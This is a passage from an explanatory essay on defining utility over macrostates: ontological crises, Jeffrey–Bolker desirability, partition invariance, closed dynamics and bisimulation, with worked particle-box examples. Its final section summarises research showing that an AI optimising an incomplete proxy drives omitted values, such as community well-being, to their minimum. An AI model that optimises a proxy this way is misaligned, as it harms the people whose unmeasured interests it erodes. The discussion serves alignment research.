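*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the restriction, using mathematics that Kosoy developed. The new bridge transform starts from the possibilities that involve the fewest running programs, so an agent can now want a program not to run. However, an agent that narrows down its beliefs must now sometimes consider new possibilities about which programs are running, which never happened under the old version. The theory also still lacks results about how well such agents would learn.

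### When the theory of the world changes

Tegmark gives an example of a goal that stops making sense. People program a machine to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. The machine begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but once it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings, it discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks that only goals expressed in purely physical quantities are guaranteed to keep making sense.

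However, physical quantities can fail in the same way. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its programmers replace its physics with a quantum theory, atoms are no longer fundamental, and the new theory may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent could avoid it by caring only about its own sensory inputs, but de Blanc rejects this because the people who build agents usually want them to change the outside world.

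He proposes translating each state in the new theory into states of the old one. The translation is a probabilistic map φ, which can divide a new state between several old ones. The utility of a new state s is then an average of the old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r)

The sum runs over the old states r, and φ(r | s) is the probability the map assigns to r when it translates s.

De Blanc finds φ with a computer search that adjusts it and a second map, which translates in the opposite direction, to make the two theories match as closely as it can. Suppose one translates a new state into the old theory, uses the old theory to predict what an action will do, and translates the result back. The result should be close to the new theory's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two theories' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

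De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It then learns there are five. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the search, with the squares numbered from the left. For comparison, the last column adds a different goal, in which the four original squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

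| New square | Old squares it translates to | Utility if only the right end matters | Utility if old squares are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | About 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With its original goal, the agent should still go to the right end. If φ sent every new state to exactly one old state, de Blanc's formula would reduce to U(x) = V(π(x)), with the old theory supplying the macrostates. The middle square is an exception because it belongs to neither old square. Its probabilities of about one half represent a compromise between two imperfect translations, not uncertainty about where the agent is. Saying that the agent should value the square at the average requires an extra assumption.

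De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and the search becomes unmanageable when there are many. It also matches theories by how they behave and what they predict, and takes no account of why the agent had its goal. Every new state must translate to some mixture of old ones, so an agent that valued souls would assign values to the states of a soulless world by their resemblance to states in its old model, even if the sensible response was to drop the goal.

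The soul and temperature examples together suggest that a goal needs a stable concept, which need not be a coarse one. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when a concept is certain to carry over from one agent to another. Suppose that two agents make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Once either agent's variable is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. The first agent can then be sure that her variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever that is, if and only if each observation alone determines hers. Temperature qualifies for a gas in equilibrium. All parts of the gas have the same temperature, so any part reveals it, and their detailed states are independent once the temperature is known.

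Many quantities that people might care about don't qualify. For example, if all 16 microstates of the four-particle box are equally likely, seeing particles 1 and 2 doesn't reveal how many of the four are on the left, but someone who earns a pound for each particle on the left would still care about that number. Wentworth and Lorell also note that some systems have no such variable, exact or approximate, so their theorem can't guarantee that every goal will survive a change of theory.

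### Moving the difficulty into the map

A sceptic can object that macro-utilities only move the problem. In the formula U(x) = V(π(x)), V may be a short table that assigns a value to ten people being alive and well. But π must then contain all of Demski's detectors, because it has to determine from a configuration of particles whether there are ten people and whether they are well.

Someone who starts from microstates needs the same detectors, which partly answers the objection. A macro-utility at least separates finding people from deciding how much their lives matter. People also apply π without being able to write it down, as a doctor does when she sees that a patient is alive. But a defender of particle-level utility can reply that U may also exist even though nobody can write it down. If an unwritten π is acceptable, the difficulty of specifying U can't by itself be a reason to prefer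 macrostates.

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) comes close to writing down part of π. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, so it requires a way of finding who has preferences and what those preferences are. Oesterheld uses cellular automata, which are simple model universes made of cells. Each cell is in one of a few states, and a fixed rule that makes no reference to agents or preferences determines the next state of the whole world.

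A structure, in Oesterheld's sense, is any finite set of cells together with their current states. He treats a utility function u as a hypothesis about what a structure is for, and assesses it with Bayes' theorem:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise u would choose this structure. P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. The formula therefore assigns higher probability to simple goals that the structure serves unusually well. Entropy, for example, increases with or without most structures, so its increase is little evidence that any of them has higher entropy as its goal. A structure's welfare is the average value that all possible utility functions assign to the whole history of the world, weighted by each function's probability given the structure. The value of the history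 is the sum of the welfare of every structure at every time.

The formula fits into a few lines of mathematics, but Oesterheld admits that nobody can compute its result, even for a simulated automaton. Applying it to the real world would require complete information about every particle and a translation of the formula into actual physics. The probabilities also need a more exact definition, because they depend on what a rational designer would choose, and decision theorists disagree about what rational choice is. The formula might even give most of the weight to trivial structures with trivial preferences, and it is hard to check because nobody can compute it.

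Oesterheld also sums over every structure in the world instead of dividing it into separate persons. He relies on the meaningless structures to receive constant utility functions, which don't affect any choice. A world of only 100 cells contains about 1.3 × 10³⁰ structures at each step, and they overlap. A person's brain, body and town would all appear in the sum. If the formula attributed the same preference to the brain and the body, it would count that preference twice, just as adding a flourishing town to its flourishing citizens can count the same welfare twice. Only the probabilities could prevent this, and Oesterheld doesn't specify them.

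## Utility over propositions, with no lowest level

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out a way to value macrostates that doesn't depend on values for microstates. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Their theory assigns both probabilities and values to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The value of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, is an average over the ways it could be true. Each of these ways is another proposition with its own desirability, so the theory doesn't require a complete description of the world.

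### The averaging formula

If A and B are incompatible propositions, meaning that they can't both be true, then

Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Dividing by P(A) + P(B) turns the weights into probabilities given that A or B is true. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) illustrates the formula with the example of a swim. The swimmer might get cramp, so the desirability of the swim is an average of the desirabilities of swimming with and without cramp. Someone who gets cramp might drown, so the desirability of swimming with cramp is itself an average. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed the main rival theory, had used the same swim as an example of a final outcome.

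In the four-particle box, suppose someone wins 10 if exactly three particles are on the left and nothing otherwise, and all 16 microstates are equally likely. "At least three on the left" covers four microstates worth 10 and one worth 0, so its desirability is (4 × 10 + 1 × 0)/5 = 8. The person then learns that particle 1 is on the left. This rules out RLLL and leaves LLLR, LLRL, LRLL and LLLL, so the desirability falls to (3 × 10 + 1 × 0)/4 = 7.5, even though the prizes have not changed.

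### Averaged and stipulated values

An averaged value depends on what someone believes about the cell's contents, whereas a macro-utility V stipulates a number for the whole cell. Someone who expected the particles to cluster, and thought LLLL as likely as the other four microstates combined, would value "at least three on the left" at 5 instead of 8, even while agreeing about all the prizes.

The two kinds of value coincide when the equality claim is true. "Exactly three on the left" is worth 10 whatever the probabilities, because every microstate in the cell is worth 10. If all that matters is how many people are alive and well, "ten people are alive and well" also has a fixed value. If it also matters whether those people are free, the averaged value changes with evidence about their freedom.

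This mixing of beliefs and values is a problem for the view, held by some economists, that a society should respect its members' preferences about outcomes but needn't share their beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Broome points out that this view requires outcomes whose value doesn't depend on probabilities, and the Jeffrey–Bolker theory has none. He considers this objection strong but not necessarily conclusive, because complete possible worlds might serve as the outcomes. Those worlds would be a lowest level, which Jeffrey and Bolker do without.

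Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, doubts that people generally have preferences that no information could change. Most people want to be wealthy and healthy, but not if the envy this aroused would lead others to kill them. He adds that maximising expected utility doesn't require anything to be desirable in itself. Those who believe in final value can reply that the example only shows wealth and health to be poor candidates for it. A hedonist would say that agony is bad in itself, whatever anyone believes about its effects.

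### Propositions without atoms

An atom is a proposition that one can't make more specific. Bolker's main theorem assumes that there are no atoms, so every proposition divides into more specific ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* justifies this with coin tosses. LLLL is an atom in the original description of the box, but "LLLL, and this coin would land heads" is more specific, and further tosses can divide it without end.

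A person can have a macro-utility, with one value for each cell of the count partition, even if there is no most detailed description of the box. For example, any proposition formed by adding coin tosses to LLLL is still worth 0, because the coin has no effect on the prize.

Atomlessness also doesn't prove that there are no complete worlds. Broome treats propositions as sets of possible worlds and just leaves out the sets that contain a single world. Demski takes the more radical view that we can start with propositions without assuming any worlds, though he notes that Jeffrey doesn't seem to have been philosophically committed to atomlessness.

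The theory also excludes propositions with a probability of zero. In a classical gas, positions and momenta vary continuously, so any exact microstate would normally have a probability of zero, and only whole regions of X would have positive probabilities. Exact microstates would then have no place in the preference ranking, as the non-existence claim implies.

However, a utility function over microstates is easy to recover. Bolker notes in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that when desirabilities are averages over sets of points, the probabilities and desirabilities together determine a utility function on the points. Roughly, the utility of a microstate is the number that the averages approach as the region around it shrinks. The function is undetermined only on a set of points with total probability zero. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory therefore shows that one can value macrostates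 without starting from microstates, but it does not rule out a utility function over microstates.

### What the axioms require

Bolker's theorem starts from a person's ranking of propositions and gives conditions under which some probabilities and desirabilities reproduce it. The person must be able to compare any two propositions, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C (transitivity). The ranking must also be continuous, in a technical sense. The other two conditions are more distinctive.

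Under the averaging axiom, if A and B are incompatible and A ranks above B, "A or B" ranks between them. If they tie, "A or B" ties with both. The axiom is hard to dispute, because without it a proposition could be better or worse than every way it could be true.

The impartiality axiom concerns a test for whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. LLLR is worth 10, and so is "LLRL or LRLL". Joining each with LLLL, which is worth 0, gives desirabilities of 5 and about 6.7. The second is higher because "LLRL or LRLL" is more probable than LLLR and so has more weight in the average. If the two results were equal, the original propositions would be equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for any third proposition that is incompatible with both and isn't worth the same as they are.

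Jeffrey wrote that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome objects that one can explain the axiom only by assuming the expected utility theory it is supposed to support, though he finds the same fault in one of Savage's axioms.

### What preferences leave open

If a ranking meets all these conditions, at least one pair of probability and desirability functions reproduces it. Usually there are many such pairs. Suppose that Ann and Ben care only about whether tomorrow is dry or wet:

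| | Probability of dry | Desirability of dry | Probability of wet | Desirability of wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Ben | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 | −2 |

Tomorrow as a whole has an average desirability of 0 for both of them. If P and Des are Ann's functions, Ben's follow from a general rule, with c = 1/2:

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × Des(A))

Des′(A) = Des(A) / (1 + c × Des(A))

The second formula never changes the order of two propositions, so Ann and Ben rank everything the same way. Nobody could tell from their rankings that Ben thinks dry weather more likely than wet and Ann doesn't. The rankings don't fix the relative sizes of the gaps between desirabilities either. For Ann, wet weather is as far below 0 as dry weather is above it, while for Ben, wet weather is three times as far below 0 as dry weather is above it.

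Probabilities become unique if the desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks there are compelling reasons against having such preferences, and instead adds axioms about which propositions a person considers more likely. He sees no reason why preferences alone should reveal beliefs, since a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely. A comment on the essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) describes the lack of uniqueness as a built-in form of imprecise probability. The value of 8 for "at least three on the left" depends on probabilities that the person's ranking of propositions may not determine.

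### Why the grain makes no difference

An option, such as taking an umbrella, is a proposition that someone can choose to make true. Given an option A and any partition into cells M, repeated use of the averaging formula gives

Des(A) = Σ P(M | A) × Des(A and M)

where P(M | A) is the probability of M given A. Now suppose that a refinement splits a cell M into smaller cells m. The same formula applies inside M:

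Des(A and M) = Σ P(m | A and M) × Des(A and m)

Substituting the second line into the first multiplies P(M | A) by P(m | A and M), which gives P(m | A). The single term for M therefore becomes a sum of P(m | A) × Des(A and m) over the smaller cells, which is what the finer partition gives directly. So refining a partition never changes Des(A). Two partitions, neither of which refines the other, also give the same Des(A), because both agree with their common refinement. Joyce calls this property partition invariance.

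The invariance holds only if one calculates the coarse values separately for each option. Suppose the person playing for the prize of 10 can either leave the box alone or fix particle 1 on the left. The coarse partition has two cells, "at least three on the left" and "fewer than three", which is worth 0.

| Option | Count partition | Two cells, averaged for each option | Two cells, using 8 for both options |
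|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the box alone | 4/16 × 10 = 2.5 | 5/16 × 8 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fix particle 1 on the left | 3/8 × 10 = 3.75 | 4/8 × 7.5 = 3.75 | 4/8 × 8 = 4 |

The last column uses 8 as a stipulated value. Anyone who relied on that value would choose to fix particle 1 over a guaranteed 3.9, and would do worse on average. A coarse partition gives the right answer only if its values already reflect how each option changes the mix inside the cells.

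Joyce argues that any reasonable theory of choice must be partition invariant, because people make what Savage called "small world" decisions, which are described with few distinctions. Savage's formula is sure to give correct results only in a "grand world", where the outcomes specify everything the person cares about.

### The case against Savage's framework

In Savage's theory, states are facts outside a person's control, outcomes are what the person cares about, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. To derive unique probabilities from preferences, Savage requires people to rank every such function, including ones that make no sense.

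The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing drinks for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". Savage's theory then requires a preference about an impossible act, one that produces this outcome when the weather is cold. Adding detail to the outcomes makes their values more stable but creates more impossible acts. Jeffrey avoids the problem because his theory can assign different desirabilities to "I drink lemonade and it is hot" and "I drink lemonade and it is cold".

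*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* bases the case for Jeffrey and Bolker on two requirements for a theory of agents that are part of the physical world. The first, austerity, is that an agent shouldn't have to evaluate things it considers impossible, such as an act that causes nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The second, richness, is that the theory should cover every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about its own choices. Savage's theory also fails the second requirement, because it assigns probabilities to states but not to acts. Bradley adds that the line between states and outcomes depends on who is deciding, since rain is a state for a farmer but an outcome for a shaman who performs rain dances.

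Defining utility only over propositions creates a problem when several people are involved. Broome's theorem about combining individual preferences into social ones requires everyone to rank the same propositions. Since a person's ranking excludes propositions they give probability zero, everyone must agree on which propositions those are.

Demski starts his argument from what an agent can think about. He treats tables and quarks equally, because the agent infers both from experience. He finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

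He returns to the agent that gets 10 for ever pushing a button and −10 for never pushing it. Suppose it assigns probability 1/4 to pushing on day 1, 1/8 to day 2 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a push, the probability that it will ever push falls to 1/3 and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. Each update is simple arithmetic only because these probabilities are convenient, as Kosoy's random-program example shows.

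A different objection is that Jeffrey's formula confuses evidence with causes. Broome illustrates this with twins who think alike and must each act nicely or nastily. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and her sister gets 0. One twin's niceness is evidence that the other will be nice too, so Jeffrey's formula gives niceness a desirability near 5 and nastiness one near 1. But each twin would do better by being nasty, whatever her sister did.

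Broome replies that the formula may give the wrong answer about what to do and still measure goodness correctly, since a twin who learned that she was going to be nice would have reason to be pleased. Joyce keeps the formula for decisions but replaces the conditional probabilities with probabilities of what would happen if the person acted. The averaging works as before, so his causal version is also partition invariant.

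### Which propositions, and how their values change

In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy objects that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offers at best a hint of how agents could value high-level things. It doesn't specify a language for constructing the propositions, or how observations should change their desirabilities. She also wants proofs that the completed theory would give agents useful guidance.

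The second gap is the easier one to fill. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, derives a rule for an agent that learns B while its basic values stay the same:

Des_B(A) = Des(A and B)

The 7.5 in the box example is therefore the desirability that "at least three on the left, including particle 1" had from the beginning. The rule also helps with Tegmark's machine, whose goal is for souls to reach heaven. If the machine had always considered "there are no souls" a possibility, it already had a desirability for everything it could do in a world without souls.

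In *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), Orri Stefánsson challenges a consequence of this rule, that learning a proposition leaves its own desirability unchanged. Jeffrey's "desirability" measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and a fact already known is no longer news, so its desirability should be zero. Schwarz answers that the two sides use different scales. One keeps the old zero, and the other moves it to the desirability of whatever the agent has just learned, so the desirability of A after learning B is Des(A and B) − Des(B). With the box prizes, "particle 1 is on the left" is worth 3.75. After the agent learns it, "at least three on the left" is worth 7.5 on the first scale and 3.75 on the second. Moving the zero shifts every proposition by the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same.

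Schwarz's rule works only when B is already among the agent's propositions. A machine whose propositions don't include a world without souls has assigned no desirability to it, and the averaging formula does little to determine one. Suppose that someone values "exactly three on the left" at 10 and then discovers that the box may be red or blue, with equal probability. For the overall value to stay at 10, the values for red and blue must average 10, but they could be 10 and 10 or 20 and 0.

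Demski hopes to fill both gaps with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to statements in a formal language while their logical consequences are still being worked out. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't let a simple betting strategy exploit it too easily. But he acknowledges that if delay had some benefit, such an agent could put off pushing the button forever while still believing it would eventually do so. Kosoy remains unconvinced that logical induction solves the problem.

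Her question about language is also a question about partitions. If an agent's propositions specify only how many particles are on the left, the agent can't express a bet on particle 1. Partition invariance guarantees the same verdict on every partition the agent can describe, but it doesn't determine which distinctions the agent should be able to describe.

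## What a partition must preserve

An agent that follows Jeffrey's formula can use any partition it can describe, but it must recalculate the average utility within each cell for every option. Giving each cell a fixed utility avoids this work if the partition keeps the right distinctions. A partition meant to define utility and guide action should therefore pass two tests.

The value test is that all the microstates in a cell are equally good, which is the equality claim applied to a particular partition. The closure test is that the partition has closed dynamics, meaning that the present cell fixes the probabilities of the next cell, whatever the microstate within it. For any two cells M and M′,

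P(next microstate is in M′ | x) must be the same for every x in M

An agent whose partition passes both tests can predict what will happen, and how good it will be, without distinguishing the microstates within a cell. Here x is the state of the world at one moment. If utility is defined over whole histories instead, x is a whole history, so nothing comes after it and only the value test applies.

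John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved that the condition above is necessary and sufficient for the cells to form a Markov chain, a process in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates their theorem and their example, the weather in the Land of Oz. Every day there is nice, rainy or snowy. The chance that the next day is nice is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so a forecaster who only wants to predict nice days can merge rain and snow into "bad weather". The merged partition is closed, but it fails the value test for a skier, who wants snow and not rain.

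### Closed dynamics in the four-particle box

Suppose that at each step one randomly chosen particle in the four-particle box switches sides, a model physicists call the Ehrenfest urn. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, uses it to explain how a gas can spread out even though every switch is as likely as its reverse. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) describes the microstates as the corners of a cube, four-dimensional for four particles, and each switch as a step along an edge. Grouping the microstates by how many particles are on each side, regardless of which particles they are, gives the count partition.

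| Partition | What happens at the next step | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the left (k) | Falls by one with probability k/4, otherwise rises by one | Yes |
| Side of particle 1 | Changes with probability 1/4 | Yes |
| Even or odd number on the left | Always changes | Yes |
| At least three on the left, or fewer | Depends on the exact number | No |

The count partition is closed because the four microstates with one particle on the left all lead to a count of zero with probability 1/4 and to a count of two with probability 3/4, and the other cells work the same way. The counts are therefore enough to answer questions about the distant future. For example, Chakraborty gives the average number of steps the box takes to return to a given count as the total number of microstates divided by the number with that count. A box that starts with all four particles on the left returns to that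 count after 16 steps on average, and one that starts with an even split returns to it after 16/6, or about 2.7.

The last partition isn't closed because its cell "at least three on the left" mixes two counts. With four on the left, the system is certain to stay in the cell, because any switch leaves three. With three, it leaves the cell with probability 3/4. Suppose a player receives £1 after every step that ends with at least three particles on the left. This partition passes the value test, since the payment depends only on the cell. But knowing the cell isn't enough to decide whether to accept 50p in exchange for the next payment. The player should refuse when there are four on the left, because the pound is certain, and accept when there are three, because the chance of the pound is only 1/4.

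We can repair the partition by splitting its cells until it closes. The chance of having at least three on the left after the next step is 0 from a count of 0 or 1, 1/2 from 2, 1/4 from 3, and 1 from 4. This separates 3 from 4, and 2 from the pair 0 and 1. The pair must then split, because a count of 1 leads to 2 with probability 3/4 and a count of 0 never does. This gives the count partition, whose five cells need no more splitting.

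Every starting partition has exactly one coarsest closed refinement. If two closed partitions both refine it, merging their overlapping cells until none overlap produces another partition. This merged partition still refines the starting one, since overlapping cells always lie in the same starting cell. It is also closed, because microstates that shared a cell in either original partition have the same chance of moving into each merged cell. Two different closed refinements therefore can't both be the coarsest, since merging them would give a coarser one.

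Without a starting partition, however, many partitions satisfy closure. The count, particle-1 and parity partitions are all closed, and each suits a different bet. The finest and coarsest partitions are also closed. The finest passes the value test for any bet, while the coarsest passes it only for someone who doesn't care what happens. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares closed levels to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b but not on the electrons in the transistors. The paper shows that the closed partitions of a system form a lattice, an ordered structure with the finest partition at one end and the coarsest at the other.

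Rosas and colleagues also point out that a closed level can be uninteresting. If one part of a system is pure noise, a partition that records only that part is closed, because no further detail would help predict the noise.

### Starting from what people can observe

Shalizi and Moore propose choosing among partitions by starting with the variables that people can measure and are interested in. If these variables don't predict their own future as well as possible, scientists look for others. For example, a ferromagnet's response to a magnetic field depends on which fields the experimenter applied earlier, but someone who also measures its present magnetisation no longer needs to know this history.

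The formal version groups two histories of observations together if they give the same probabilities for all future observations. Shalizi and Moore call the resulting groups causal states. These states form a Markov chain and predict future observations as well as the full history does. Apart from exceptions with probability zero, any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well is a refinement of the causal states. So for a given set of observables, the causal states are the unique coarsest description that keeps everything useful for prediction.

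Suppose an observer of the box sees only whether at least three particles are on the left. A single observation is a poor guide to the next one, but the record is much better. When the observation changes from "fewer" to "at least three", there must be exactly three on the left, since the number changes by one at a time. If the next observation is "at least three" again, there must be four. Continuing in this way gives five causal states:

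| Current run of identical observations | Number on the left | Chance of seeing "at least three" next |
|---|---|---|
| "At least three", an odd number of times | 3 | 1/4 |
| "At least three", an even number of times | 4 | 1 |
| "Fewer", once | 2 | 1/2 |
| "Fewer", an even number of times | 1 | 0 |
| "Fewer", three, five or more times (odd) | 2 (probability 3/4) or 0 (probability 1/4) | 3/8 |

These rows don't match the five cells of the count partition, since the last row covers two counts and a count of 2 appears in two rows. In a classical gas, the laws of motion give each microstate only one possible past, so sorting histories also sorts microstates. In the randomly switching box, RRRR and LLRR can have the same recorded past, so sorting histories doesn't always separate them, and a causal state describes what the observer can infer. A utility function over macrostates needs sets of microstates,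 so for this box one would have to split the cells directly, as in the previous section.

Causal states can also be coarser than the observations. Shalizi and Moore describe someone who measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year. The molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that one measurement doesn't help predict the next, so all the histories belong to a single causal state. This is fine for prediction but can fail the value test. If someone tosses a fair coin beside the gas at every step and pays the observer £1 for heads, the result doesn't help predict later observations. Histories that differ only in how the coin landed therefore share a causal state, even though the observer prefers heads.

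The partition therefore depends on the time between observations as well as the choice of observables. Schulman and Gaveau reach a similar conclusion in *Coarse grains* with a different method, which groups microstates that the system moves between quickly. They apply it to a particle wandering around a ring of 50 sites. Over 10 steps, sites more than 10 apart can't share a group. Over 1,000 steps, all the sites are almost equally close, so they might all end up in one group. For many distinguishable particles, the method doesn't group microstates by density, because exchanging two distant particles takes a long time even though it leaves the density the same.

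Shalizi and Moore accept that people choose what to predict, writing that "Nature has no preferred questions." Once someone has made that choice, the dynamics determine the causal states, but a different choice generally leads to different ones.

### Starting from rewards

Computer scientists use a similar construction for Markov decision processes, which model an agent that acts. A Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward for each state, and probabilities for the next state under each action. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. In *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, Dean, Givan and Leach (2013) call a partition homogeneous if any two states in the same cell have the same reward and, under every action, the same probability of moving to each cell. A homogeneous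 partition passes both the value test and the closure test. States that can share a cell in such a partition are called bisimilar. Castro and colleagues credit this notion to Givan, Dean and Greig in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that finds the coarsest homogeneous refinement of any starting partition. One can start by grouping states by reward and then split cells as in the box. The order of the splits doesn't affect the result. An agent that plans with the final cells finds the same best policies and values as one that plans with all the states.

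The result also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent can only watch, and earns £1 at each step for every particle on the left. The count partition is then homogeneous. Now give the agent a second action, which moves particle 1 to the other side instead of letting a random particle switch. This action takes LRRR from a count of 1 to 0 but RLRR from 1 to 2, so the count partition is no longer closed. Splitting its cells by the side particle 1 is on gives the common refinement of the count and particle-1 partitions, which has eight cells and is enough for both actions.

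Bisimulation can't determine which microstates are equally good, though, because the rewards are one of its inputs. The algorithm returns a single cell if all 16 microstates of the box have the same reward, and 16 cells if their rewards all differ. Using the partition to determine the rewards would therefore be circular. The procedure also can't rule out any micro-utility, since each one is constant within every cell of some partition.

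The closure test is still useful to someone with an independent view of what matters. Consider two worlds in which ten people are alive and well today, but in one of them an asteroid will hit tomorrow. If the reward for each day depends only on how people are doing that day, the two worlds have the same reward today. The closure test separates them because they lead to different cells tomorrow. An agent can therefore use a coarse partition to record final value and a finer one to plan. The finer partition adds distinctions, such as the path of the asteroid, that matter only for what they lead to. V doesn't have to change, because each new cell takes the value of the larger cell that contains it. So if a coarse partition isn't closed, the agent has a reason to plan in more detail, but not to think that the extra details have final value.

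### When closure is only approximate

A small change in the dynamics can break exact closure. For a given partition, only a vanishingly small share of Markov chains close exactly, according to *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022). The count partition of the box is closed only because every particle is equally likely to switch. If particle 1 instead switches with probability 0.28 and each of the others with probability 0.24, a count of 1 leads to 0 with probability 0.28 when particle 1 is the one on the left and 0.24 otherwise. The count partition is then no longer closed, though the particle-1 and parity partitions still close exactly.

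Dean and colleagues deal with this by allowing a tolerance ε. Two states can share a cell if their rewards, and their probabilities of moving to each cell, differ by at most ε. The count partition in the modified box meets the condition on probabilities with ε = 0.04. The agent can then plan with a range for each probability, here 0.24 to 0.28 for the move from 1 to 0. Planning for the worst case within these ranges gives a policy with a guaranteed minimum value in the original problem.

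Exact closure gives a unique coarsest partition, but real systems rarely satisfy it. Approximate closure is easier to achieve but can allow several equally coarse partitions. Suppose that three groups of microstates in a cell leave it with probabilities 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, and the tolerance is 0.05. The middle group can join either of the others, but all three can't stay together. Dean and colleagues show that either choice can turn out better, depending on how other cells split later.

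An agent that faces only one kind of decision may need less than either test requires. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five ways of grouping states. The strictest preserves the rewards and the probabilities of the next step, while the most permissive separates states only if their best actions differ. A walker who should take an umbrella in both drizzle and a downpour can merge the two when deciding whether to take it, even though the walker prefers drizzle. But the merged cell helps little in deciding how much to pay for a taxi.

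### The cost of leaving out something valuable

The value test can fail because someone has left something people value out of the utility function. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent optimises such a function. Each state in the model is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. The agent's proxy utility rises with each of only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. In the terms used here, the proxy is a macro-utility on a partition that merges all states with the same values of those J attributes. This partition fails the value test because merged states can differ in the omitted attributes, and so in U.

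Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. U is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the site starts with high diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

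| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the site has plenty of diversity and little revenue. After the midpoint, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain in revenue or engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because keeping one any higher uses resources that could raise the proxy.

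Ending at the minimum need not lower utility. If all four attributes had started at 2, U would have risen from 8 to 14.1. By their main theorem, for any such proxy and any chosen level of utility, however low, each omitted attribute has a threshold. If the attribute can fall below it, complete optimisation of the proxy eventually brings utility down to the chosen level or lower.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

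- Utility, the proxy and the use of resources are continuous. Utility and resource use rise with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes.
- The states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.
- The agent pursues the same proxy forever and pushes it to its maximum, or without limit if it has none.

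Compactness, the least obvious of these conditions, holds, for example, when utility and resource use are sums over the attributes, each unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. It fails if two goods trade one for one. If utility is the sum of two attributes and resources limit that sum to 10, an agent that maximises only the first can reduce the second as far as it likes, and utility is still 10. Omitting an attribute also causes no loss when goods don't compete. In the four-particle box, fixing particle 1 on the left doesn't push any other particle to the right, so a player who is paid for all four loses nothing by attending only to the first. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every omission causes a loss, but many valuable things do compete for time, money and space, with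 diminishing returns.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain in utility. In the website example, this would be safe but useless, because all the resources are already in use and nothing can improve unless diversity or well-being falls.

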